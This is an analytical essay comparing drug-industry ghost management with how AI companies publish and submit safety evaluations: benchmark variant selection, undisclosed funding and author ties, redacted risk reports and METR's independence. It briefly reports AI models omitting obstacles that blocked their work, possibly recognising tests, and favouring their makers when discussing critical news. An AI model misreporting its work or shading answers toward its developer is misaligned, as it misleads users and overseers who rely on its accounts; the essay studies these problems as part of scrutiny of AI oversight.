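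If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the published score overstates the model by about 15 points. The overstatement would be about 6 points with two variants and about 20 points with 27 variants. Retesting the top-scoring variant would remove the exaggeration, because luck doesn't carry over to a second test, but a reader who sees only one score has no reason to ask for a retest.

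The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, which reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its operators disputed the paper's analysis and said that any developer was free to submit more models. The 20 points in the worked example are not an estimate of what Meta gained.

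A company can also pay for the test used to measure its models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. The previous best was 2 per cent. A post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then complained that contributors had not known who was funding the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50.

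More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and The Decoder reported, citing the post, that they still did not know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI had been unable to reveal it earlier because of a non-disclosure agreement. Epoch AI admitted mistakes and said that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems. The Decoder also reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately but told readers that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the held-back questions. Some of the specialists whose names gave the test its standing therefore didn't know about the sponsor, but unlike many guest authors on drug papers, they had done the work themselves.

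### Outside experts

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen authors, argued that far-reaching AI regulation should require strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues found that five of the authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors have unlisted affiliations and that the views are their own, but it doesn't name the companies. Readers could have judged the argument better if they had known about these ties. But nothing suggests that any company planned or drafted the article, so the resemblance to PC(2) is weak.

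The best evidence of how common such ties are again comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for authors who, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover, had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or written papers with their staff. Of the 295 articles, 49 per cent had at least one such author, but only 20 per cent showed a link to industry anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie.

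The ties were concentrated in a small group. Only 21 per cent of authors had a tie, and the most connected tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support. Academic editors were more likely than authors to have a tie (34 per cent), and none of the published articles disclosed an editor's ties.

The most common kind of tie in the study was past collaboration, and having once written a paper with a Google employee is a weak reason to suspect someone's later work. The study also didn't check whether articles with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies, so it offers no evidence of an equivalent to the funding effect in drug research. It did find that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. The companies may have steered researchers towards users' behaviour, or they may have had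 more to offer the people who already studied it.

Nobody has made the same count for AI safety, where company researchers are a much more visible part of the field. Seven of the twelve board members of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, worked for companies in 2025, according to *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025). University researchers also build on models that companies make. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used a pretrained model, nearly always one made by a company. They caution that, without proof of intent, such reliance is very hard to tell apart from useful collaboration.

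Company papers are also cited more. In the collection that Strauss and colleagues assembled, they averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Drug companies work hard to get such attention, but AI companies may not need to, since researchers have their own reasons to read about the models they use every day.

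## The case that AI research is different

Ghost management works because a drug company can attach its research to somebody else's reputation. AI companies seldom need to do this. They publish most of their safety work under their own names, and readers of a system card know whose product it covers. Sismondo's objection to hidden authorship therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI companies, but it is only part of his complaint.

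### Research under the company's own name

Trust probably explains this difference. Doctors discount what a drug company tells them about its own drug, so the company needs a professor to appear as the author. AI researchers already treat the leading companies' staff as experts and cite their papers heavily, so an outside academic's name would add little. Open authorship suits the companies for now, but that could change if people came to trust them less.

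A reader who knows the author still can't see what the author dropped, delayed or reworded. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 report on the dangers of its own models had a public and a private version. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Brinsa (2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

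METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate on that figure, but it left out the doubt. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this in November, and only because an outsider had seen both versions.

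AI companies can also borrow independence from outside evaluators. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a summary of an assessment by METR. METR (2026) explains that it drafted the summary, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR signed off on the final text. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own.

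With PC(2), the company's side wrote the paper and the professors approved it. METR wrote its own text for the system card and the company could edit it, which is much better, and METR disclosed the arrangement. But the text still appears under an independent group's name after the company had a chance to change it.

To find out how much open authorship is worth, somebody would have to compare the studies a company published with all those it started. A company could make this possible by giving an outside body a dated list of planned evaluations before running them. The list would reveal no results or trade secrets, and the outside body could see which evaluations were never reported.

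### Companies that publish bad news

Drug companies have a narrow interest in making their products look good, but AI companies have published findings that make theirs look worrying. When OpenAI released two models in November 2026, it reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The same month, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

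Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, accepts that the tobacco analogy has limits because some leading figures in AI do highlight the risks of what their companies are building. But Hiscott also reports a cynical interpretation, in which executives who stress or overstate the danger can present themselves as the only people able to deal with it. Regulators may then rely on them for guidance, which would give the companies more control over their own oversight. In a hostile post on X, Kevin Bass (2026) argues that safety organisations around Anthropic "drive hype for the models" and increase the chance of regulatory capture, where the company would shape the rules meant to restrain it.

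Sismondo's work gives this suspicion some support. Drug companies have promoted disorders to sell treatments for them, and an AI company that sells both powerful models and protection against them could similarly gain from fear. As a general theory, though, the suspicion is too broad, because if both favourable and unfavourable findings count as marketing, no publication could ever be evidence of candour.

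Some dangers imply that a model is powerful, but OpenAI's finding is about a fault that implies a poor one. A coding assistant that doesn't mention a missing file is a worse product, and it is hard to see how admitting this would impress anyone. OpenAI still published the finding, though it softened the news by reporting that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced the omissions.

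Anthropic's announcement fits the cynical interpretation better. It appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, and investors may well like to read that progress is speeding up. But American securities law makes companies liable for materially false statements in an S-1, which discourages boasting.

The August risk report also fits poorly with the cynics' view. If Anthropic had wanted to advertise its speed, it could have rounded 1.97 up to two. Instead it chose wording that made the acceleration sound smaller, which looks more like an attempt to seem comfortably below a worrying figure. One sentence can't settle the motive, but it suggests that AI companies sometimes have reasons to play down danger, even when they are known for warning about it.

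Someone with access to a company's unpublished findings could provide better evidence. They could check whether results that make a model look powerful are more likely to reach the public than results that make the model look unreliable or the company look careless. If both kinds were equally likely to come out, the cynical interpretation would be much weaker.

### What outsiders can check

Few universities can afford to repeat a large drug trial, but anyone can buy access to a released AI model and test it. This gives AI research an advantage over medical research. If a company exaggerates what its model can do, or hides a fault that ordinary use would expose, outsiders may contradict the company within days.

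However, testing a released model doesn't reveal what the company found in its own tests or what it is doing with models it hasn't released. The FDA had a full record of the antidepressant trials, but no regulator has one for AI companies' internal tests, so outsiders generally have to ask the company for internal evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the kind of outside scrutiny a company can agree to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa adds that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR did not ask to try those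 models itself and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index that combines benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also reported that other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A company that did this analysis alone could have reported only a figure near either end without inventing anything, which is how Sismondo thinks bias usually enters drug research.

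Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep back "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals, but a company could give the same reason for withholding nearly anything important about its progress. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

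Anthropic's formal power over METR's texts varied during 2026, and so did its use of that power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the strictest terms.

| METR's work for publication in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card, September | Could review and edit | METR approved the final text |
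| Review on misalignment, October | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes, same conclusions |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October, but it removed a great deal in November under a more limited right, probably because the material differed. The October review relied on a risk report that Anthropic had already written, while the November assessment drew on the inner workings of its research. Readers can therefore learn less about an evaluator's freedom from its contract than from a record of what the company removed.

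In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) details the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR can publish its analyses without approval, but Anthropic can demand the removal of information in agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its approval to publish.

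Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment, but it did provide free use of its models. METR is funded by donations and, according to its donation page, doesn't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Anthropic does directly pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for this work. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. It wants their funding to come eventually from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet.

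In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, which weakens the charge about independence. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of problems with a staff survey. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and not to Anthropic's safeguards. Guest authors on drug papers rarely criticize their sponsors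 in this way. Gyges is right about authority, though, because Anthropic invited METR in and could stop doing so, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to be independent, because it belongs to a British government department and doesn't need the companies' money. In December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and wrote in an accompanying blog post that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the two models' hacking ability. This confirmation is useful, but agreeing with a company's alarming judgement is an easier test of independence than contradicting a reassuring one. It is also unclear from the abstract whether OpenAI could review the findings before publication.

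New laws cover some of the tests that AI companies don't publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They can redact trade secrets but must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their evaluations, including the results, and to give the documents to the EU's AI Office if it asks.

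Officials can therefore learn things that the public can't. But neither law requires companies to register each test before running it, so officials who receive a summary have no independent list to check it against. Companies still largely decide which tests to run and how to describe them.

A register alone would not make AI evidence as easy to check as a drug trial. Regulators and drug companies agree in advance on what a trial will measure, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. Until they do, the best available test would be to give a second team the evidence METR saw and see whether it reaches the same answer.

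### Channels that drug companies lacked

Drug companies pay sales representatives and specialists to bring their message to doctors one at a time. An AI company has a product that answers millions of people's questions, including questions about the company itself. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models are less critical of the companies that made them.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. They then gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked about the stories using 25 question templates. The questions included whether a story was correct and how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, and were not told which model had written each answer.

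Some models are more favourable to every company, and some companies' scandals are worse than others, so comparing simple averages would have been misleading. Finke and Casper adjusted for the usual effect of each model, story, template and grader, then measured how much more favourable models were to their own makers. The difference was 15 per cent of the full scale for xAI's models, 8 per cent for DeepSeek's, 5 per cent for Anthropic's and 4 per cent for OpenAI's. They found no evidence of a difference for Alibaba's, Meta's or Google's models.

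The difference is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. Nobody could notice a difference of 0.14 in a single conversation, just as the funding effect in drug trials appears only when someone compares many studies. In one of the more obvious examples, a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a billing problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 advised them not to change "anything significant" about their relationship with the company.

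Finke and Casper can't tell why this happens. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or caused the bias by accident, perhaps by training them on its employees' writing. The models might also have developed the bias without anyone encouraging it. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to be careful about harming the company's reputation, but the passage concerns harm caused by Claude's own actions, so it is weak evidence of a plan to soften bad news. The results for Google and Meta show that a company can build a popular model without a measurable bias of this kind.

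At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model tested was the least biased. That could be a real improvement, or newer models could be better at recognising a test. The study used news stories, and nobody has shown that models favour their makers when describing safety research. Researchers could test this by asking models from several companies to summarise the same critical evaluations, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic, and comparing the summaries.

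AI also makes the papers themselves easier to produce. In *We risk a deluge of AI-written 'science' pushing corporate interests*, the behavioural scientist Comerford (2025) begins with Wyeth's ghostwritten articles and warns that one person can now produce several plausible papers in hours. His evidence is a jump in health studies that link a single factor, such as eating eggs, to a single outcome, such as dementia. Journals published about four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Comerford accepts that many of these may have come from academics trying to improve their careers, so the increase is evidence that such papers have become easy to write, but it doesn't establish who paid for them.

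A large trial costs far more than a writer, so drafting papers with a model would save little of the cost of ghost management, and a model can't supply a respected specialist's name. But using a model could make the practice harder to uncover. A company that drafted papers with its own model would need fewer outside writers, so it would exchange fewer emails of the kind that exposed Wyeth, and fewer people could later describe what the company had asked them to do.

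AI companies could go further, because many of their experiments are also cheap to run. A company could run an evaluation in dozens of slightly different ways and have a model write up the most flattering version. No public evidence shows that any company has done this. Comerford recommends that researchers publish their plans in advance and show how their results change under other reasonable analyses.
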